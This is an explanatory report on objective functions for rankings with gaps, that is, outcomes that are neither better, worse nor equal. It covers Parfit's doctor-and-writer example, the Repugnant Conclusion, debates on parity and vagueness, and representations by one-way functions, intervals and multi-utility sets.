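# Objective functions for outcomes that are neither better, worse nor equal

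## What it means for two outcomes to be neither ranked nor equal

An objective function assigns a number to every possible outcome, so that whoever is choosing can look for the outcome with the highest number. Economists usually call it a utility function. Anyone who uses one assumes that, for any two outcomes, either one is better than the other or they are equally good. Many philosophers and economists doubt this. They point to pairs of outcomes, often very different in kind, where neither is better but the two are not equally good. In this report, a "gap" means any such pair, whatever the explanation for it.

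In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Derek Parfit (2016) compares becoming a fairly successful writer, a doctor, or a slightly more successful writer. He supposes that being a fairly successful writer would not be worse than being a doctor, and that being a doctor would not be worse than being a slightly more successful writer. But being a fairly successful writer would clearly be worse than being a slightly more successful one.

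A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between x and y and between y and z, it also holds between x and z. "Taller than" is transitive, but "friend of" is not. Parfit's three lives show that "not worse than" need not be transitive either. They don't show this for "better than", because a counterexample would need at least two pairs in which one life is better than the other. Here the only such pair is the two writers, since the more successful writer's life is better than the less successful writer's.

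If the doctor's life and the fairly successful writer's life were equally good, anything better than the writer's life would also be better than the doctor's, and one more favourable review might be enough to settle the choice of career. Parfit finds that incredible. He blames the view, which he calls the Linear Model, that the goodness of a thing is its position on a line. On this model, if one of two things starts out better than the other and slowly deteriorates until it is worse, the two must be exactly equal at some moment. Parfit thinks there need be no such moment when the two things differ greatly in quality.

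If he is right, an option that is better in one respect and not worse in the others may still not be better overall, contrary to what people often assume. Suppose a doctor's life has slightly longer holidays than a writer's. It is better as regards holidays and not worse as regards career, but it may still not be the better life.

### Rankings, completeness and gaps

The relation "at least as good as" is enough to define the others. A ranking of a set of outcomes is a relation of this kind that is transitive and in which every outcome is at least as good as itself (mathematicians call it a preorder). For any two outcomes x and y there are then four possibilities:

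| Is x at least as good as y? | Is y at least as good as x? | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | x is better |
| no | yes | y is better |
| yes | yes | x and y are equally good |
| no | no | gap |

A ranking is complete if, for any two outcomes, one is at least as good as the other, so that the last row never occurs. In a complete ranking, "not worse than" means the same as "at least as good as", so it is also transitive. In a ranking with gaps, the two phrases differ in meaning, because when there is a gap between two outcomes, neither is worse than the other, but neither is at least as good as the other.

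Authors use different words for gaps. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, "incommensurable" means what "gap" means here, while "incomparable" applies only where no positive value relation holds between the two things. Other writers treat the words as synonyms, or call two things incommensurable when one is plainly better but nobody can say by how much. That last case is not a gap, because the two things are still ranked. For example, oatmeal may be a better breakfast than cereal without being better by any definite amount. Possible explanations for a real gap include incomparability, a fourth relation called parity, and vagueness about which outcome is better.

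The plausibility of completeness depends partly on what is being ranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. It is doubtful that everyone should be able to rank those outcomes, but there is no similar doubt about a set of investment portfolios. The plausibility of completeness also depends on what a preference is. If preferences are identified with choices, as some economists do, completeness follows automatically, because a person who must choose will choose something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice, and a person can choose without having made such a judgment.

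Many decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that the gaps in an incomplete ranking can be filled without breaking any other requirement, especially transitivity. Parfit's example meets this condition, because one could rank the doctor's life above both writers' lives, below both, between them, or equal to either, and all five resulting rankings are transitive. But each ranking includes a comparison that Parfit denies. For instance, if the doctor's life is equal to the fairly successful writer's, it is worse than the slightly more successful writer's.

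Transitivity has also been questioned. Larry Temkin has argued that the feature that matters most may change with the pair being compared. Speed might decide between cars A and B, safety between B and C, and beauty between A and C, so A could be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better than" means. The money pump is a more practical argument for transitivity. Suppose someone thinks B is at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, yet A is better than C. Starting with A, this person will swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to get A back, ending up with the same car and less money. Parfit agrees with Broome about "better than", and his case for gaps needs it to be transitive because he aims to show that one can give up completeness and keep the rest.

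### Why one utility function leaves no room for a gap

A utility function u gives each outcome x one real number, u(x). It represents a ranking if u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y. A ranking that some utility function represents must be complete, and the proof takes two lines:

1. For any outcomes x and y, u(x) and u(y) are real numbers, so u(x) ≥ u(y) or u(y) ≥ u(x).
2. Hence x is at least as good as y, or y is at least as good as x, and the pair is not a gap.

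In Parfit's example, suppose we give the fairly successful writer's life a value of 5 and the slightly more successful writer's life a value of 6. However many decimal places we use for the doctor's life, any value above 5 makes it better than the first writer's life, any value below 5 makes it worse, and 5 makes the two equally good.

The proof depends only on the order of the numbers, not on how far apart they are, so cubing them all would not change the ranking they represent. It does need the phrase "exactly when". A looser rule could give higher numbers to better outcomes without implying that an outcome with a higher number is always better. Such a rule allows gaps in the ranking, but nobody could then infer the ranking from the numbers. The converse also holds for finite sets of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory gives the theorem that a utility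 function exists for such a set if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive.

Most real choices involve risk. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with probabilities that add up to one. Its expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities: EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ). If a holiday in Amsterdam has utility 0 and one in Cardiff has utility 1, a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam has expected utility 3/4. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a ranking of lotteries fits this formula, for some utility function, if and only if it is transitive and complete and satisfies two further axioms about mixtures of lotteries.

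### Early doubts about completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about the completeness axiom. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) quotes a passage in which they called it "very dubious" whether treating the axiom as valid was an appropriate or even convenient idealization. They thought it was a question of fact whether people can always say which of two things they prefer. They defended the axiom by saying that the rival method of the day, which grouped bundles of goods into curves of equal preference, needed it too. They saw that a kind of utility with several dimensions was still possible without completeness, but did not develop the idea.

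Decision theorists in the 1950s also noticed the pattern of Parfit's three lives in people's preferences. Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and in 1958 R. Duncan Luce published a version that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, built a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that does not assume that every pair of alternatives is comparable. He rejected this assumption, known as completeness, only partly because real people fail to meet it. They fail to meet the other axioms too, and an axiom can be a good standard even if people fall short of it. He also found completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", in a passage that Lederman (2023) reproduces at length in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. Someone who has no definite preference between two lotteries is not obviously irrational.

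McCarthy and colleagues now call the importance of allowing for incomplete preferences "beyond dispute". That seems fair for preferences, but it does not automatically carry over to goodness. A person may lack a preference only because they haven't made up their mind, which is no evidence that the outcomes themselves have no order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on incommensurable values reports that some philosophers still hold that any two outcomes are comparable in value. On one such view, apparent gaps in the ranking reflect our ignorance; on another, the logic of comparative words like "better" rules gaps out. Aumann's argument does not refute either view. Parfit makes a stronger claim than Aumann, and makes it about goodness. He thinks the imprecision would remain even for someone who knew all the facts.

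Anyone who accepts gaps therefore has to represent the ranking by something other than one utility function (the best-known proposal is a set of several functions) and still find a sensible way to choose, which is not trivial. If a slightly more successful writer is willing to swap any life for one that is not worse, she could swap her life for the doctor's, then swap the doctor's for the fairly successful writer's, and end up with a worse life than the one she had.

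### Populations and the Repugnant Conclusion

Philosophers argue most about gaps in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Its standard examples give each person a level of lifetime wellbeing, a number for how well their whole life goes for them. A life at level zero is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Lives above zero are worth living, though only barely if they are just above it, and lives below zero are bad for the people living them. Parfit uses such numbers but warns that they are too precise, and they are best read as shorthand.

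On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains a greater sum of wellbeing. To see why someone might reasonably hold this view, suppose that one woman can give her child a better life by having a treatment during pregnancy, and that another can have a child with a better life only by postponing her pregnancy and so having a different child. In his earlier work, Parfit held that it should make no difference that the second case involves two possible children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains that a straightforward way to capture this judgment is to count the total quantity of whatever makes life worth living and ignore whose life it is in.

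Total wellbeing can grow through numbers as well as through quality of life. Ten billion people at level 100 have a total wellbeing of one trillion, and two trillion people at level 1 have twice that. If N people live at a high level h, then any population of more than N × h/e people at a tiny positive level e has a greater total. Parfit compares this to a vast heap of milk bottles that each hold a single drop and together hold more milk than any full bottle. The total view therefore implies what he named the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population whose members have lives barely worth living would be better, other things being equal. His original 1984 wording, quoted in *Repugnant Conclusion* (Ryberg 2019), required the first population to number at least ten billion.

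Some defenders of the conclusion think it repels people only because nobody can properly imagine such numbers. Parfit disagrees, because people can understand the claim that no number of barely good lives would be better than many excellent ones without picturing the number, and he thinks most people believe it.

The total view gives every population a single number, so its ranking is complete, with no gaps. Completeness alone does not lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. A ranking by average wellbeing is also complete, but it puts the smaller, happier population first. Completeness matters because it limits the possible replies to arguments for the conclusion. Parfit observes that most of these arguments assume that comparisons of value are precise. A typical argument starts from a population of excellent lives and moves to a much larger one whose members are all slightly worse off, then repeats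 the move until the lives are barely worth living. Someone with a complete ranking has to judge each new population better than, worse than or exactly as good as the last, while someone who allows gaps can reject all three judgments at many of the steps. Since "not worse than" is not transitive, a long run of such steps does not settle how the last population compares with the first.

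## Testing what kind of relation a pair shows

When neither of two outcomes seems better, there are at least five possible explanations: a tie, ignorance of which is better, vagueness, incomparability and parity. An objective function that suits one of these cases will misdescribe the others, so it is worth trying to identify the case before choosing a function.

### The small-improvement test

The usual first step is to make one of the outcomes slightly better and compare again. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, imagines Katie, who lives in Sweden and is choosing between two holidays in North America. Few places are better for watching polar bears than Churchill, in Manitoba, but the trip is expensive. Florida's beaches are less exciting and cheaper. Suppose that neither holiday seems better for her overall. The test then has three steps:

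1. Take 5 kronor (about half a euro) off the price of the Churchill trip. The discounted trip is better than the original one.
2. If the original trip and Florida were equally good, the discounted trip would therefore be better than Florida as well.
3. Ask whether the discounted trip is better than Florida. If it isn't, the original trip and Florida were not equally good.

It is hard to believe that 5 kronor could decide between polar bears and beaches, so the two holidays do not seem to be equally good. (Elson adds 5 kronor to the price instead, which tests the same thing from the other side.)

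If the small improvement does make one option better than the other, the two weren't necessarily equal before. Joseph Raz called an improvement's failure to do this "the mark of incommensurability". But Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, points out that Raz allowed for incommensurable options without the mark, where any improvement to one would make it better than the other. Very different things can also be equal. Chang, in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, gives the example of coffee with whiskey and coffee with chocolate. If enjoyment comes only in coarse grades, the two drinks could be equally enjoyable, and any real improvement to one might make it more enjoyable than the other.

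The test also relies on Katie's judgments, and she may not know which holiday is better. Suppose Florida is slightly better for her, by an amount worth 200 kronor, but she can't tell. A discount of 5 kronor won't help her tell, so she will give the same answers as someone facing a real gap. Donald Regan has defended the view that all apparent gaps are of this kind, at least for one conception of the good. Chang, by contrast, doubts in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* that there is always a precise truth, which people are merely too stupid to discover, about whether one more dollar of salary makes one career better than another. Her doubt is reasonable, but the test can't confirm it. If Katie learned every fact about prices, bears and her own tastes and still couldn't rank the holidays, that would rule out ignorance of ordinary facts, but she might still not know how much those facts matter.

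Vagueness can produce the same answers. Elson suggests a simple model in which each holiday has a score for price (higher if it is cheaper) and a score for adventure, and its total is α × price + adventure. Suppose Florida scores 60 for price and 30 for adventure, while Churchill scores 40 and 41. Churchill wins by 61 to 60 if α is 0.5, but Florida wins by 66 to 65 if α is 0.6. A tiny discount on the Churchill trip raises its total at both weights, but Florida still wins at 0.6. If nothing settles which weight is right, it is indeterminate which holiday is better, both before and after the discount, even though each weight gives a complete ranking.

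A sharpening is an acceptable way of making a vague word precise. Rabinowicz adopts supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness on which a statement is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither. In the example, if 0.55 is also an acceptable weight, the holidays tie at 63 on that sharpening, so the statement that they are equally good is neither true nor false. If "better" may be vague, then, the small-improvement test does not even show that equality is false.

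### The chaining argument for parity

If a pair passes the test and neither ignorance nor vagueness explains the result, many philosophers would conclude that the two things are incomparable. Chang thinks this is premature, and describes a fisherman who believes that if two things are comparable, one must be better. When he meets someone whose catch is exactly as good as his own, he concludes that the catches are incomparable. He has overlooked equality, and people who recognise only better, worse and equal may have overlooked a fourth relation.

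The story makes a fourth relation conceivable, and the chaining argument is meant to show that it exists. Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity*, asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo is more creative. Her argument also needs Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, sets it out roughly like this:

1. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative.
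2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because he is much more creative.
3. A chain of possible sculptors leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, in which each differs from the next only by a small improvement in a single respect.
4. A small difference in a single respect cannot turn a comparable pair of this kind into an incomparable one.
5. So Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the chain, including Michelangelo.
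6. Since none of the three usual relations holds between them, a fourth one does.

Elson objects that this looks like a sorites argument, a fallacy that relies on a vague word. For example, someone with £1 is not rich, and one more pound can't make a person rich, so someone with a million pounds is not rich. Suppose that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable, that the worst sculptors are plainly worse than Mozart, and that there are borderline cases in between. The fourth premise would then seem true for the same reason that "one more pound can't make a person rich" seems true, and the argument would fail in the same way. If the boundary is sharp instead, some single small improvement does end comparability. The fourth premise is just the claim that none does, and the chain adds no support for it.

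Elson does not claim to have refuted parity, or even to have proved that the argument for it is a fallacy. The argument about money must contain a mistake, because everyone knows that a millionaire is rich, but nobody has grounds to be as sure that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable.

Chang replies that two things are comparable only because some particular relation holds between them, so "comparable" can be vague only if "better", "worse", "equal" or "on a par" is vague too. Elson's objection doesn't seem to depend on denying this, though Chang thinks it does. In his picture, "worse than Mozart" is vague when applied to the borderline sculptors, although it is plainly false of Michelangelo. Chang's other arguments against vagueness concern pairs like Mozart and Michelangelo and don't address the sculptors halfway along the chain. Someone who doubts the fourth premise therefore has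 little reason to accept the conclusion. A more informal reason remains, which is that calling both men creative geniuses already sounds like comparing them.

### Broome's case for vagueness

Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, argues that there are no definite gaps for parity or incomparability to explain. He imagines a continuous chain of churches, each more impressive than the next, and compares them with Stonehenge. Stonehenge is less impressive than St Peter's in Rome but far more impressive than a gospel chapel in Stoke Pewsey. For some churches in the middle, there is no definite answer. Broome calls this hard indeterminacy if it is false that the church is more impressive than Stonehenge and also false that Stonehenge is more impressive. Only this kind gives a definite gap. If both statements are neither true nor false, he calls it soft indeterminacy, which is vagueness.

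To rule out the hard kind, Broome uses what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. He states it for all comparatives, including "more impressive" and "redder". In his example, each new suburb in Canberra has to be named after the greatest Australian who does not yet have one. Suppose you find that it is false that Wye is a greater Australian than Exe, but not false that Exe is greater than Wye. Exe should plainly get the suburb, and Broome thinks this could not be so plain unless Exe were the greater Australian.

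Suppose that the churches in the middle are cases of hard indeterminacy. We would expect the upper edge of this zone to be blurred, so that for some churches it is neither true nor false that they are more impressive than Stonehenge. For these churches it is definitely false that Stonehenge is more impressive. By the collapsing principle, they are therefore more impressive than Stonehenge, so they are not borderline cases. A zone of hard indeterminacy must then have sharp edges, which Broome finds implausible because nobody could detect where they are. He concludes that the whole zone is vague. If every sharpening of "more impressive" is also a complete ranking, as he thinks likely, then it is true that each church in the zone is more impressive than Stonehenge, less impressive or equally impressive, but none of the three is true by itself.

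He admits that his own view still leaves a sharp boundary between the churches of which "more impressive than Stonehenge" is true and those of which it is not true. He finds this awkward but accepts it because he thinks the alternative is worse.

Rabinowicz rejects the collapsing principle because of a counterexample by Erik Carlson. Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every respect that clearly matters, but Alf has rhetorical skills that Beth lacks. Such skills don't make anyone a worse philosopher, and it is indeterminate whether they make anyone a better one. So it is false that Beth is better and indeterminate whether Alf is, which contradicts the principle. Broome doubts that it could be indeterminate whether a feature contributes to value at all. But denying such indeterminacy to keep the principle seems hard to justify, since people often have disagreements about what makes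 someone a good philosopher that no fact would settle.

In the case of Alf and Beth, the doubt is only whether Alf is better or equal. To defend definite gaps, Rabinowicz needs a case where the doubt is between better and a gap. His example is adding a person whose wellbeing is near the top of a range within which additions make the world neither better nor worse. Broome could reply that this example assumes what is in dispute, so Rabinowicz's argument depends mostly on Alf and Beth. Rabinowicz also points out that Broome's argument, even if it succeeds, shows only that no pair is definitely a gap, which doesn't imply that there are no gaps.

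Chang instead replies to Broome that options such as careers can't always be arranged in the kind of chain he uses, because a small change may bring in a new sort of value or spoil the balance of the whole. That may be true of many careers, but her own chaining argument requires a chain for Mozart and Michelangelo, and Broome's argument applies wherever there is a chain. In her paper on imprecise comparability, she also allows that it may be indeterminate whether one outcome is better than its neighbour or on a par with it. The collapsing principle rules this out, so she must also reject that principle.

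Chang's positive argument against the vagueness view is about stipulation. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, people can settle the question by deciding to count him as bald. Someone who can't rank a career in investment banking against one in interior design can declare that banking is better, but how the careers compare remains an open question. Chang calls this open question "resolutional remainder" and says it has nothing to do with anxiety or high stakes. A teacher who arbitrarily declares one child's finger painting more beautiful than another's leaves the same kind of question open, even if little depends on it.

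Elson, answering an earlier version of this argument, asks what the open question could be. If two people agree that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, they have nothing left to argue about on grounds of creativity, because anyone who picks Mozart on those grounds thinks he is more creative. Chang can reply that the open question is which relation holds, and that the answer is parity, but this assumes that a fourth relation exists. Chang also argues that a rational person may move from banking to design and then to a banking job with no bonus, which would be a mistake on the vagueness view. This argument depends on the controversial claim that such a sequence is rational.

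Elson thinks that the vagueness view can do without the collapsing principle. Words of praise and blame are often vague, if only because the facts they depend on are. For instance, if a rich person who gives £5 a month to charity is stingy and a poor person who gives the same amount is not, then "stingy" is vague wherever "rich" is. The weights that people give to different considerations, like price and adventure, are seldom exact either. So vagueness will produce apparent gaps whether or not parity exists, and someone who believes in a further relation needs to give a case that vagueness can't explain. This is a good reason to try vagueness as an explanation first when a comparison depends on weighing several things against each other, but it doesn't show that vagueness explains every such case.

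### Defining parity by permissible preferences

Carlson, in a paper of his own on defining parity in terms of betterness, complains that Chang's positive account of parity is sketchy. Rabinowicz offers a more exact one, based on the idea that a thing is valuable if it is fitting to favour it. Joshua Gert had noticed that this idea leaves room for more than three value relations, because what a person must prefer is different from what a person may prefer. Rabinowicz's definitions are:

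- x is better than y if one must prefer x to y.
- x and y are equally good if one must be indifferent between them.
- x and y are on a par if one may prefer x to y and one may also prefer y to x.
- x and y are incomparable if one must neither prefer either of them nor be indifferent.

A preference here is a disposition to choose one thing over another. It can't be a judgment that one thing is better, since someone who knows that two things are on a par would be wrong to judge either better. Indifference is also a disposition, a settled readiness to choose either. When two things are incomparable, a person may still have to choose between them, but without any such disposition. Rabinowicz is not sure that any things with the relevant kind of value are really incomparable. His most promising example is Sophie's Choice, where a mother has to choose which of her children to save, and it seems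 wrong either to prefer one child or to be indifferent.

These definitions lead to a simple model. Let K be the set of all permissible preference rankings. Each of them is transitive, but it may contain gaps. Then x is better than y if x is above y in every ranking in K, and x and y are on a par if some rankings in K put x above y and others put y above x. Suppose that K has three members, and that Mozart+ is a Mozart who lived a little longer and wrote another Requiem:

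| Position | Ranking 1 | Ranking 2 | Ranking 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Mozart+ | Michelangelo | Mozart+ |
| Middle | Mozart | Mozart+ | Mozart and Michelangelo |
| Bottom | Michelangelo | Mozart | |

Mozart+ is above Mozart in every ranking, so he is the better artist. Michelangelo is below both in the first ranking and above both in the second, so he is on a par with both. The small-improvement test detects this pattern.

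For any pair x and y, one can prefer x, prefer y, be indifferent, or have no disposition. At least one of these attitudes must be permissible, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible combinations of permissible attitudes, of which four are kinds of parity. In another combination, only preferring x and being indifferent are permissible. By Rabinowicz's definitions, x is then neither better than y nor equal to it, though he thinks x is at least as good. An ordinary ranking would record x simply as better, so K can contain more information than the ranking derived from it.

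The model also allows for vagueness, because it may be indeterminate whether some ranking belongs to K. If every sharpening of K includes the first two rankings in the table, Mozart and Michelangelo are definitely on a par. If only some sharpenings include a ranking that puts Michelangelo above a much greater version of Mozart, it is indeterminate whether this greater Mozart is better than Michelangelo or on a par with him. Broome's principle rules out this combination of parity and vagueness, but the model shows that the combination is at least consistent.

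### Is imprecise equality parity?

Parfit described the doctor's and writers' lives as imprecisely equally good, and also used the phrase "imprecisely better". Chang accepts the second phrase as describing one way of being better. For example, achieving a lifetime goal is much better than enjoying a gourmet meal, but nobody thinks it is exactly 6.4 times better.

Chang argues that imprecise equality is not a kind of equality, because equality is transitive and imprecise equality is not. In Parfit's example, a doctor's life is imprecisely equal to each of two writers' lives, yet one writer's life is better than the other's. She concludes that imprecise equality is a fourth relation, distinct from better, worse and equal. Chang identifies it with parity, which she describes as a difference in value that has a size but no direction. When one thing is better than another, the difference has a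 size and a direction. When two things are equal, the size is zero, and when they are incomparable, there is no difference, not even one of zero. She then uses parity to answer the Continuum Argument without appealing to lexical superiority.

Chang is right that imprecise equality is not equality. It is less clear that it must be parity, because we would also expect transitivity to fail if the things were incomparable. Chang notes that Parfit's explanation of "imprecise equality" fits incomparable things too, unless one adds that the two things are comparable. She also concedes that the evidence that Parfit wanted only three basic relations is mostly circumstantial. If he was willing to accept a fourth, he could accept her argument and change only the name of his relation.

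### What each diagnosis means for an objective function

The diagnoses call for different mathematical objects:

| Diagnosis | Representation |
|---|---|
| Tie | One utility function that gives both outcomes the same number |
| Ignorance | A probability for each of several complete rankings |
| Vagueness | A set of sharpenings, usually complete rankings |
| Parity | A set of permissible rankings that disagree about the pair |
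| Incomparability | A set of permissible rankings that all leave the pair unranked |

If Katie is merely ignorant, one complete ranking is correct, and she can assign a probability of, say, 0.7 to the rankings that put Churchill first and update it as she learns more. On the vagueness and parity views, no single ranking is the correct one, so there is no fact for her to assign a probability to. Someone who averages over the rankings anyway is treating the case as one of ignorance.

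The same set of rankings can represent either vagueness or parity. The rankings of Katie's holidays with weights of 0.5 and 0.6 might be two sharpenings of "better" or two permissible preferences. The claim that one holiday is better or that they are equally good is true if the rankings are sharpenings, since it holds on both, but false if they are permissible preferences. If the limits of what is permissible are themselves vague, one needs a set of such sets.

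Incomparability fits least well with utility functions. Every utility function ranks every pair, so none can be a permissible ranking of two incomparable outcomes. Two functions that disagree about a pair together still represent its outcomes as neither better, worse nor equal, but using them also suggests that it is permissible to prefer either outcome. Someone who believes in incomparability denies this in a case like Sophie's.

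## Choosing a numerical form for a ranking with gaps

Suppose that how good a life is depends on two things, security and creative satisfaction, and that every life has a score for each. Parfit's two writers and his doctor, together with a second doctor who has a slightly better post, might score like this:

| Life | Security | Creative satisfaction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a fairly successful writer | 10 | 40 | 50 |
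| A+, a slightly more successful writer | 11 | 41 | 52 |
| B, a doctor | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| B+, a doctor with a slightly better post | 41 | 11 | 52 |

Suppose also that nothing settles how much security makes up for a loss of creative satisfaction. Then one life is at least as good as another exactly when it scores at least as high on both. A+ is better than A, and B+ is better than B, because the first life in each pair scores higher on both. The other four pairs (A and B, A and B+, A+ and B, A+ and B+) are gaps.

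No utility function represents this ranking, because it would assign each life a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Someone who still wants numbers can accept a single function that represents the ranking only partially, give each life an interval instead of a number, or use several functions together.

### One-way functions

The sum of the two scores is a one-way function, which economists usually call a Richter–Peleg function. Gorno and Monteiro (2025), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, define such a function u by two conditions:

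- If x and y are equally good, then u(x) = u(y).
- If x is better than y, then u(x) > u(y).

Anyone who reads the sums as utilities will get all four gaps wrong. A and B have 50 points each, and A+ and B+ have 52 each. So A+ looks better than B, B+ looks better than A, and the pairs with equal sums look equally good. Majumdar and Sen made the general point in 1976 that when two outcomes have the same value on a one-way function, they may be equally good or there may be a gap between them. When the values differ, the outcome with the higher value may be better or there may be a gap.

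The sum is more reliable as a guide to choice. Suppose x has the highest sum of the available options, but some available option y is better than x. By the second condition, y would have a higher sum than x, which contradicts x having the highest sum. So maximising a one-way function always leads to a maximal option, meaning one that no available option is better than.

Maximizing a one-way function may not lead to every maximal option, though. If the only options are A+ and B, both are maximal, but the sum always picks A+. Gorno and Monteiro prove that if a ranking has any one-way function, then for each menu it has one that gives its highest value to exactly the maximal options. But there may be no single function that does this for every menu. In the example, such a function would have to give A+ and B the same number, because both are maximal when they are the only options, and A and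 B the same number for the same reason. A+ and A would then have the same number, although A+ is better.

White proved in 1980 that every maximal option comes out highest on some one-way function, but this function may have to be more complicated than a weighted sum. Suppose a balanced life C has scores of 24 and 24. None of the four lives in the table is better than C. But if security has weight a and creative satisfaction has weight b, the average of the totals for A and B is 25(a + b), so at least one of them has a higher total than C, which gets 24(a + b). People who compare lives by weighted sums will therefore never choose C when A and B are available, whatever weights they use. They could choose C if they gave each life its lower score plus a hundredth of the sum of its two scores, which is also a one-way function.

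Every ranking of a finite or countably infinite set of outcomes has a one-way function, but some rankings of larger sets have none. One example, from the ethics of future generations, ranks endless sequences of generations, each with a level of wellbeing between 0 and 1. One sequence is at least as good as another if finitely many of its generations could swap places so that every generation has at least as much wellbeing as its counterpart in the other sequence. Basu and Mitra proved in 2003 that no function of these sequences both rises whenever some generation gains and none loses, and stays the same whenever finitely many generations swap places. Gorno and Monteiro show that these two properties are exactly what a one-way function for this ranking requires, so it has none.

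The problem disappears when there are finitely many generations, because the sum of their wellbeing is a one-way function. So when the number of people is fixed, someone can use total wellbeing to choose between outcomes without accepting the total view.

### Intervals

We can represent the imprecision Parfit describes by giving each outcome a range of values instead of a single one. Then x is better than y if the lowest value of x is above the highest value of y, and the ranking has a gap where two ranges overlap. This works for Parfit's three lives if, for example, we give the fairly successful writer's life the range 2 to 3, the more successful writer's 4 to 5, and the doctor's 1 to 6.

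It stops working when we add the second doctor. Write l(x) for the lowest value of x and h(x) for the highest.

1. A+ is better than A, so l(A+) > h(A).
2. B+ is better than B, so l(B+) > h(B).
3. Suppose that A+ is not better than B. Then h(B) ≥ l(A+).
4. Putting these together, l(B+) > h(B) ≥ l(A+) > h(A), so B+ is better than A.

Any choice of intervals therefore makes either A+ better than B or B+ better than A. In the example, both pairs are gaps, so no intervals can represent the ranking.

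The intervals would have to be both narrow and wide. One writer is only a slight improvement on the other, so their intervals must be narrow for one to lie wholly above the other, and the same is true of the two doctors. But every writer's interval must also overlap every doctor's, which requires wide intervals. With only one doctor, we could make his interval very wide, because it did not have to lie wholly above or below any other.

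The most natural way of finding the intervals can produce a gap where there is none. Suppose we let the weight on security vary from 0 to 1, give creative satisfaction the rest, and record the lowest and highest total for each life. A then runs from 10 to 40 and A+ from 11 to 41. These intervals overlap, which would mean a gap between A and A+, although A+ has a higher total at every weight. Recording only the two ends loses the fact that the same weight applies to both lives.

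Intervals can still serve as a cautious summary. If the lowest total for x is above the highest for y, then x has the higher total at every weight and is therefore better. But x can also be better when the intervals overlap. In finance, a payoff's certainty equivalent is the sure amount of money that is exactly as good as the risky payoff. Rudloff and Ulus (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences*, observe that someone whose preferences have gaps may have no such amount. They work instead with the amounts the person prefers to the payoff and the amounts the person considers worse than it. There may be a range between them that the person cannot rank against the payoff. This approach gives a useful bound on prices, but two payoffs with overlapping ranges may still be ranked, as A and A+ are.

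It also matters whether an overlap stands for a gap or a tie. In economic models that follow a 1956 paper by Luce, people are indifferent between two things if the difference is too small for them to notice. Gorno and Monteiro point out that a complete preference relation has no one-way function if indifference is not transitive. If A tied with B, and B tied with A+, a one-way function would have to give all three the same number, but it would also have to give A+ a higher number than A because A+ is better.

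### Sets of utility functions

The two scores do represent the example if we keep them separate. Call the security score s and the creative satisfaction score c. The set {s, c} is a multi-utility set, because x is at least as good as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every function u in the set. The other relations follow from this definition:

- x is better than y if no function gives y a higher number and at least one gives x a higher number.
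- x and y are equally good if every function gives them the same number.
- There is a gap if one function gives x a higher number and another gives y a higher number.

The set of functions ranks one life as at least as good as another only if every function in the set gives the first life at least as high a value. A+ has 11 for security and B has 40, but A+ has 41 for creative satisfaction and B has 10, so this pair is a gap. The other three gaps arise in the same way.

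Efe Ok developed this kind of representation in 2002. Evren and Ok (2011) showed in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations* that every ranking has a multi-utility set if the functions need not be continuous and their number is unlimited. The proof defines a function u_z for each outcome z, where u_z(x) is 1 if x is at least as good as z and 0 otherwise.

1. Suppose that x is at least as good as y. By transitivity, x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so u_z(x) ≥ u_z(y) for every z.
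2. Suppose instead that u_z(x) ≥ u_z(y) for every z. This includes the case where z is y itself, so u_y(x) ≥ u_y(y) = 1, and x is at least as good as y.

*Intergenerational Preferences and Continuity* (2024) notes that the result covers even complete rankings that have no utility function. Philosophers represent some of these rankings by ordered lists of numbers. But the proof uses a separate function for each outcome, and each function jumps from 0 to 1, so it is of little practical help. Most of Evren and Ok's work concerns continuous or nearly continuous functions, which do not jump in this way when an outcome changes slightly.

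The sum was a one-way function because it added up the functions in a finite multi-utility set. Bosi, Sbaiz and Zuanon (2026) point out in *Maximal Elements of Preferences on Compact Spaces from Optimization of One-Way Utilities* that any such sum is one-way. If x is better than y, no function in the set is lower for x and at least one is higher, so the sum is higher for x.

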